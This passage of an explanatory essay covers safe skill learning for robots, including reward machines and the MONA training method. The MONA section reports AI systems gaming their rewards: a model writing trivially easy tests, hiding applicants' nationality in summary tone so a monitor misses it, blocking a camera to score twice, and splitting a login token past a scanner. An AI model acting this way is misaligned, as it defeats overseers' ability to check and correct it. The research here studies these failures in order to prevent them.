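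A robot can also cause little harm in a test because it stays still, which isn't evidence that the method has learned what people want. On three of the five robots in a room with hazards, LSD caused little harm because it barely learned to move. HaSD had to rely mostly on the feedback to learn anything on those robots.

### From a sample to every skill

HaSD's skill code is continuous, so nobody could judge every skill. Instead, human feedback trains a reward for states and actions, which applies to every code. If people reject a few examples of crossing the spill, the network can learn to penalise crossings by skills that nobody has watched. This is an advantage over approving skills one at a time.

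The learned reward is reliable only for behaviour that the examples cover well enough. Suppose one stretch of behaviour in 1,000 shows the robot near the vase. The 1,400 pairwise comparisons in the human check would include about three such stretches, and 40 comparisons would probably include none. The network would then have to extrapolate people's preferences about the vase from other examples. Training makes this worse because it steers the skills towards whatever the network rates highly, including behaviour it rates highly by mistake.

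When Lin and Brown flipped some of the choices at random, violations increased but task reward hardly changed. A designer who monitored only the task reward wouldn't notice that wrong answers were weakening the safety rule.

The tests sampled 1,000 or 2,000 skills and mostly reported averages, which are useful for comparing methods but don't show that every skill is acceptable. An average cost of 6.7 could mean that most trips briefly enter a hazard or that a few trips spend a long time in one. Even a 1% chance of a serious accident per errand gives a robot a 63% chance of at least one in 100 errands.

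### When a new policy combines the skills

A high-level policy can combine skills in ways that nobody saw during training. Lin and Brown prove that no combination breaks the rule if every skill is optimal for its learned reward, the rule forbids particular actions outright, and each skill has a safe way to continue from wherever the last one stopped. These conditions are strict, and a robot that is already sliding towards the spill when a skill takes over may not meet the last one.

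Real skills aren't perfect, so they also prove a limit on the expected number of violations:

violations ≤ m × δ / K

Here m is the number of skills used in a run and δ is how far the worst skill falls short of the best achievable total. With δ = 0.5 and K = 10, one skill can cause at most 0.05 violations on average, but a run that uses 100 skills can average up to 5. In the experiments, the high-level policy could switch skills at every step, which makes m large.

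The robot can break a limit on a total even when each of its skills stays within that limit. Suppose it may take at most one step of a two-step trip in the spill. One skill steps in the spill and then on dry floor, and another does the reverse, so each stays within the limit. But a high-level policy that starts with the first skill and switches to the second after one step takes both steps in the spill. Lin and Brown suggest running each skill for longer. Running one skill for the whole trip removes the problem, but leaves the high-level policy little to combine.

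Random combinations, like those Kim and colleagues tested, are also easier to keep safe than deliberate ones. A high-level policy is trained to choose whichever combination earns the most task reward, which may be the one that cuts across the spill. Kim and colleagues' trained policies did maintain high safety rates, but on tasks that didn't require the robot to break its limits. HaSD's high-level policy still incurred more than half the cost of the unaligned one. Someone who knows about a hazard when setting the new task should therefore account for it in the high-level reward as well.

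### During discovery or afterwards

Human feedback during skill discovery can direct practice towards acceptable skills, so the agent wastes less time on skills that someone will delete. The simplest alternative is to let the agent discover skills freely and then delete the bad ones, but this can leave nothing useful. For example, if only 2% of the skills that deliver a glass of water are acceptable, an agent that learns 50 of them at random has a 36% chance of learning no acceptable one.

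*Skill Preferences* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2021) offers a compromise for agents that learn from existing recordings. Methods that extract skills from recordings also copy the bad behaviour in them. The paper's method, SkiP, uses human preferences to decide which behaviour to extract, and then more feedback to train the agent on a task. It helped a simulated kitchen robot complete tasks with several steps. But if every recording shows the robot crossing the spill, SkiP can't extract a route round it.

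Filtering has advantages too. People judge skills that are no longer changing, and they can filter again when their preferences change. Feedback during discovery has to be given throughout a long training run, when the agent may not yet have shown its worst behaviour. The HaSD experiments didn't test deleting bad skills from an agent trained with LSD, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the timing of the feedback.

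The two approaches work well together. A designer can use feedback to steer discovery and then test the finished skills before anyone relies on them. The test needs fresh human judgements because training has fitted the skills to the reward model, which would probably give high scores to any flawed skills that its own errors produced.

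## Giving instructions through learned skills

After the designers have trained the robot with feedback and deleted the skills that failed their tests, somebody still has to tell it what to do. Suppose a tenant of the building wants the parcel fetched and the spill avoided. She can express this by choosing among skills that the agent invented only if three conditions hold:

- Stable meaning: a skill does the same thing in a new place as it did where she learned what it does.
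- Sufficient vocabulary: the skills can express what she wants, including what the robot must never do.
- Safe combination: a sequence of acceptable skills is itself acceptable.

Much of the evidence on the first two comes from robots that take instructions in ordinary language.

### Sentences in place of codes

A tenant can't tell what a command like "Run skill 17" will make the agent do. One remedy is to have the high-level policy give its commands in words. Jiang and others did this in 2019 in a simulated world where an agent could push objects around. Their low-level policy learned to follow written instructions, and their high-level policy learned which instruction to give next.

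SayCan, a Google robot system from 2022, used a language model as the high-level policy. The model rated how useful each skill on a fixed list would be for the person's request. A learned value function estimated how likely the skill was to succeed from the robot's current position, and the robot ran the skill with the highest product. With invented numbers, a robot that has no key and a request for the parcel might give:

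| Skill | Useful for the request | Likely to work now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the store room | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Fetch the key | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

The robot sensibly fetches the key first. Neither number measures whether anyone has given permission.

Newer systems replace the fixed list with a vision-language-action model, or VLA, a network that turns camera images and a written command into movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, writes the two-level version as

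π(actions | history, instruction) = π_low(actions | current view, z) × π_high(z | views so far, instruction)

Here z is the command that passes between the levels. It is often a sentence, but it can also be a path, a picture of the goal or a type of motion.

Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, treat each sentence as an option and compare ways of connecting the levels. Each figure for their simulated table-top tests is an average over five tasks with 200 trials each. The last column shows how many pieces of fruit a real two-armed robot put on the plate of the matching colour.

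| System | Short tasks | Long tasks | Indirect instructions | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | 69.6% | 25.3% | 50.9% | 3 of 15 |
| Simple two-level system | 69.6% | 40.6% | 66.5% | 9 of 15 |
| Best two-level system | 78.2% | 67.1% | 80.9% | 12 of 15 |

The best system's planner reasoned before answering, used notes from earlier episodes and waited for a success detector to confirm each command. In simulation, it also received contact information that a real robot wouldn't have, showing which objects were touching. On the real robot, the system still did best without this information, although the test used only 15 pieces of fruit.

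These robots learned their skills from recordings of people's demonstrations, usually with a description attached, rather than inventing them from nothing. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes the decisions of SayCan and similar systems as easy to interpret but typically reliant on skills that somebody else defined. An agent trained with METRA has no descriptions of its skills, so someone would have to add them afterwards.

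### Does a command keep its meaning?

Skills without descriptions often fail the stable-meaning condition, as METRA's did when the robot started somewhere new.

Commands in words can lose their meaning too. Hu and colleagues further trained a widely used VLA on a single instruction. When a planner used it for three longer tasks, the success rate fell from 73% to 32%, because the VLA had become less responsive to other instructions. In another test, their worst controller was the one trained further on demonstrations from the same simulator used for testing. They suspect it could no longer handle small changes in wording. After an update, people might therefore have to relearn what a robot's commands mean.

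Planners have the same difficulty. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) describes a controller that learns from the instructions in a dataset but, in use, receives instructions written by another model. The goal is to make these instructions match the robot's actions. When Hu and colleagues had the planner predict how long each command would take, it did worse than a simple timer, probably because the controller's behaviour varied too much.

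It also helped to let the system try a task ten times and have a language model summarize what the controller could and couldn't do. The success detector, which checks whether a command had its intended result before the planner gives the next one, helped too, even when it made a moderate number of mistakes.

Checks like this matter more as plans get longer. If a robot does what each command describes 95% of the time, and failures are independent, it carries out a ten-command plan as described only about 60% of the time. But the detector checks only the result, so it would still count a run as a success if the robot crossed the spill on its way to the store room.

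### Enough words, including "never"

A robot can learn a skill that no instruction will trigger. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, point out that a robot trained to wipe a table with a towel also learns to grasp a towel and to move left. If the training recordings are labelled only "wipe the table", no command triggers either skill separately.

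To fix this, they had other models write more descriptions of the recordings. This turned 38,000 task labels into 206,000 subtasks and nearly 2 million commands. Some commands name a subtask ("reach for the carrot") or a single motion, and others give a path for the gripper or a point in the camera image. Pointing helps when the robot can't identify an object by name, or when several objects are of the same kind. On a real robot arm, planners that could choose among these kinds of command outperformed earlier two-level systems.

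The same approach might name skills that an agent discovered without a task, since it needs only recordings of the behaviour. The names would be a model's guesses, and someone would have to test them in new places.

Longer instructions still don't capture everything a person wants. *EDITH* (2026) describes language as conveying only the part of a person's intent that she puts into words, and adds signals such as gaze and gestures. For example, if a tenant says "bring me that one" while looking at a parcel, anyone who can follow her gaze can tell which parcel she means.

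Prohibitions are harder to give. Choosing a skill tells the robot what to do, but "keep off the spill" has to hold during every skill. Every kind of command that Chen and colleagues list describes something to do. A tenant could draw a path around the spill, but she would have to draw one for each errand.

In the two-level formula, a prohibition can also be lost between the levels, because the person's instruction goes to the high-level policy and the low-level policy receives only z. If the tenant says "fetch the parcel and keep off the spill" and the planner passes on "go to the store room", the controller never receives the instruction to keep off the spill. The language-alignment system avoids this problem by giving its controller both the original instruction and the planner's. But the controller also has to know how to obey a prohibition, which it may not have learned if its training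 data described only what robots did.

Deleting skills is an imprecise substitute. Suppose a robot's skill for reaching the store room takes it through the spill when it starts from the north, but along a dry route when it starts from the west. Deleting the skill would remove the safe route along with the dangerous one. The feedback methods that shape skills during discovery can teach the robot a dry route from both sides, if somebody knows about the spill early enough.

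Some prohibitions can work whichever skill is running. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google system in which a planning model directs a vision-language-action model (VLA) and can stop the robot if a person comes too close. Google also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether the planner refuses unsafe commands to the VLA, recognizes impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. The announcement gives no scores. A successor system, presented in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026), followed in November, and its stated aims include improved safety.

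### Two approved skills and a locked room

An agent can meet the first two conditions and still do something nobody approved. Suppose the store room also holds other tenants' parcels, so the building's manager wants the caretaker present whenever the robot goes in. She reviews two skills:

| Skill | What she had in mind when she approved it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the key | The caretaker has asked the robot to bring it | The robot holds the key |
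| Open the store | The caretaker lends the robot the key, goes with it and takes the key back | The robot is in the store room |

Each skill does exactly what its name describes. With just "fetch the key", the robot can't get into the store room, and with just "open the store", it can get in only when the caretaker lends it the key. With both, it can go in alone at any hour. A high-level policy rewarded for delivering parcels has an incentive to learn to use one after the other, because this avoids waiting for the caretaker.

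The manager was wrong to approve "open the store" without writing down the situation she had in mind. An option already has a place for this information, its initiation set. If she limits "open the store" to states where the caretaker is present, the sequence fails the check, because "fetch the key" can end with the caretaker elsewhere.

In general, a sequence of skills is safe if each skill is acceptable from all its approved starting states and can end only in states where the next skill is approved to start. A sequence therefore passes if every consecutive pair in it passes. This greatly reduces the checking needed, because 50 skills form only 2,500 ordered pairs (including each skill followed by itself), however long the sequences are.

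The shortcut has two requirements that learned skills may not meet. First, the designer has to know every state in which a skill might end, but tests of a learned skill only sample these states. Second, the recorded state has to include everything the rule depends on. If the manager allows one visit to the store room per day, the robot's state has to include whether it has already been there that day. The two skills that each spent one step in the spill broke a limit on the total because the state didn't include the steps already spent there.

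### Writing the rule as a machine

Reward machines, which Toro Icarte and others introduced in 2018, give a rule the memory it needs. A reward machine is a small diagram of stages. As the robot moves, a detector reports events such as "key picked up", and each event can move the machine to another stage and produce a reward. The manager's rule might look like this:

| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
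|---|---|---|---|
| No key | Picks up the key | Has key, alone | 0 |
| Has key, alone | Caretaker arrives | Has key, escorted | 0 |
| Has key, alone | Enters the store room | Failed | −1 |
| Has key, escorted | Caretaker leaves | Has key, alone | 0 |
| Has key, escorted | Reaches the parcel | Finished | 1 |
| Any unfinished stage | Steps in the spill | Failed | −1 |

The task ends at "failed" or "finished". Waiting for the caretaker earns 0, so even if nobody comes, the robot has no reason to go in alone. If "failed" also earned 0, the robot would be indifferent between waiting forever and breaking the rule.

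A reward that depends on past events doesn't fit a Markov decision process. Adding the machine's stage to the robot's state solves this, so ordinary reinforcement learning works. The robot can also learn a separate skill for each stage. However, a skill that aims only at the next event can make the whole trip longer, as happened with the skill that took the nearest exit.

The main advantage for someone giving instructions is that the rule refers to events rather than skills. The manager can write it without knowing what code 17 does, and it covers any combination of skills that leads to the same events. She can also read it, unlike a reward that a network has learned from her choices.

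But someone has to list the events and build a reliable detector for them. The robot can break the vase without penalty because the vase isn't in any row. If the detector recognizes the caretaker by a uniform, the robot might learn to wait until a uniform is hanging nearby. Detailed rules also grow quickly. A machine that tracks which of ten items the robot has collected, in any order, needs 2¹⁰ (1,024) stages.

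If the robot learned its skills before anyone wrote the machine, the high-level policy can choose only among those skills, which may not include a way around the spill.

### Approving steps in place of outcomes

A reward machine needs someone to foresee the bad combination. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to remove the agent's reason to look for one. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest total of

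reward now + discounted value of what follows

MONA replaces the second term:

reward now + an overseer's approval of the action

The overseer, who may be a person or a model, predicts whether the action will be useful later. The agent learns only from the current step, as if the discount factor γ were 0. It can still carry out long plans, but only because the overseer approves of each step.

Under ordinary training, the robot learns to fetch the key because doing so leads to the valued parcel, even if the manager disapproves. Under MONA, it learns to fetch the key only if she approves. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to influence the current approval, for example by making an action look better than it is.

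MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent follows an undesired strategy that earns a high return, and at least two of the strategy's steps are each necessary but not enough alone. Getting the key and then opening the store room has this structure, but MONA doesn't prevent that combination automatically. If the manager always approves of both skills, the robot will learn both and can run one after the other. She has to judge "open the store" in its actual situation, with the key in the robot's gripper and the caretaker absent.

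### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with MONA in three settings. In the two with language models, both methods used the same feedback, so the difference in results came from how far back each carried the reward.

In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned one reward for writing correct tests and another for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

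In the second, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the decision marked as correct, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way encoded nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for one nationality than another. The monitor, which looked for mentions of nationality, almost never detected this. The MONA model scored about as well as a model could without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application made little difference to its results.

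The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a grid with two boxes and a hole. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees this happen. An agent can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports results from the original work's neural-network version and adds a test in which the approval comes from a learned model:

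| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

Exact approval came from the values of a policy that already did the task properly. The designer of a new task wouldn't have such a policy, so learned approval is more realistic, but Heath's agent mostly failed at the task when trained with it. Heath attributes this to a short training run of 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that rarely finishes the task has little chance to cheat at it, so the 0% in the last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

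The source of the approval also matters. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the result as approval for the summary. The summaries again contained the hidden nationality, because the agent learned to influence the fixed copy. Approval has to be based on whether a step looks sensible beforehand, not on how well it turns out.

### What approval costs

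MONA agents almost always earn less measured reward than ordinary ones, because they aren't trying to maximize the total. This can be an improvement when the measured reward is wrong, as the programming results show, but when the reward is right, the agent misses good plans that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016 and which MONA would probably not have learned. Experts first took the move for a blunder and later thought it brilliant.

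A designer can recover some performance by letting the agent look a few steps ahead. In Camera Dropbox, an agent with noisy approval could not do the task without this lookahead, but agents that looked too far ahead learned to block the camera.

Farquhar and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the risks from existing systems were too limited to justify the drawbacks, and recommended better monitoring first. They also warned that training an agent against a monitor could teach it to evade the monitor, and gave the hypothetical example of an agent that compresses malicious code to get past a scanner. In 2026, OpenAI's long-running model similarly split a login token in two to get past a scanner, although this may have had a different cause.

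### How large should a step be?

Nobody can approve a robot's every movement, so skills are an obvious unit for approval. Hu and colleagues recommend that a planner on a timer give a new command every four to eight seconds. A five-minute task then contains 38 to 75 commands, whereas a robot that moves ten times per second makes 3,000 movements. A person could read 38 one-sentence commands before the robot starts, or ask for changes to some of them.

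This is the best argument for giving instructions through skills, and it is stronger when the skills match things people already have words for. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that people could then correct the agent at the level of skills. However, they also compare skills to the layers of a computer program, which make the overall design easier to see but can hide important details.

A skill's name hides its details in the same way. In *τ0-VLA* (2026), for example, the low-level policy decides how to carry out each subtask. A person who approves "bring the glass of water" hasn't been told whether the humanoid will carry it in its hand or on its back. More detailed commands, like those of Chen and colleagues, would show more of the method but give her more to read.

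MONA has the same limitation, because it does not prevent harm within a single step. In the programming setting, the model could still cheat in one step by writing a program that returned the answers needed to pass its tests. If each skill counts as one step, crossing the spill on the way to the store room is also a single-step failure. Farquhar and colleagues advise making a step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. A long skill is therefore suitable as a single step only if somebody has tested how it behaves from the places where it will start.

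### When approval becomes the goal

Approving a subgoal can also teach the agent to value it for its own sake. Suppose the manager gives 0.05 for each step the robot waits with the key, because holding the key looks promising, and 0.1 once for setting off to the store room. The parcel adds 0.31 to the value of setting off, as before.

| Choice | Total for an ordinary agent (γ = 0.9) | Reward a MONA agent considers |
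|---|---|---|
| Wait with the key for ever | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Set off for the store room | 0.41 | 0.10 |

The ordinary agent waits, which is another case of conflating means and ends. The MONA agent sets off, because it can't add up approval that it expects later. The overseer only has to rate the better step higher and doesn't have to get the sizes of the ratings right. If she rated waiting even slightly above setting off, the MONA agent would wait too.

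This protects against an agent that plans to collect approval, but not against one that learns the wrong habit. If the manager approves of fetching the key in almost every training episode, the network may learn to fetch keys whenever it sees them, like the agent that collected keys it couldn't use. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates, and that a model might behave badly for other reasons. Their three settings weren't designed to test whether agents keep pursuing steps after people stop approving of them. A designer could make the habit less likely by including training episodes where the key is useless or the visitor needs it, and having the overseer withhold approval for fetching it.
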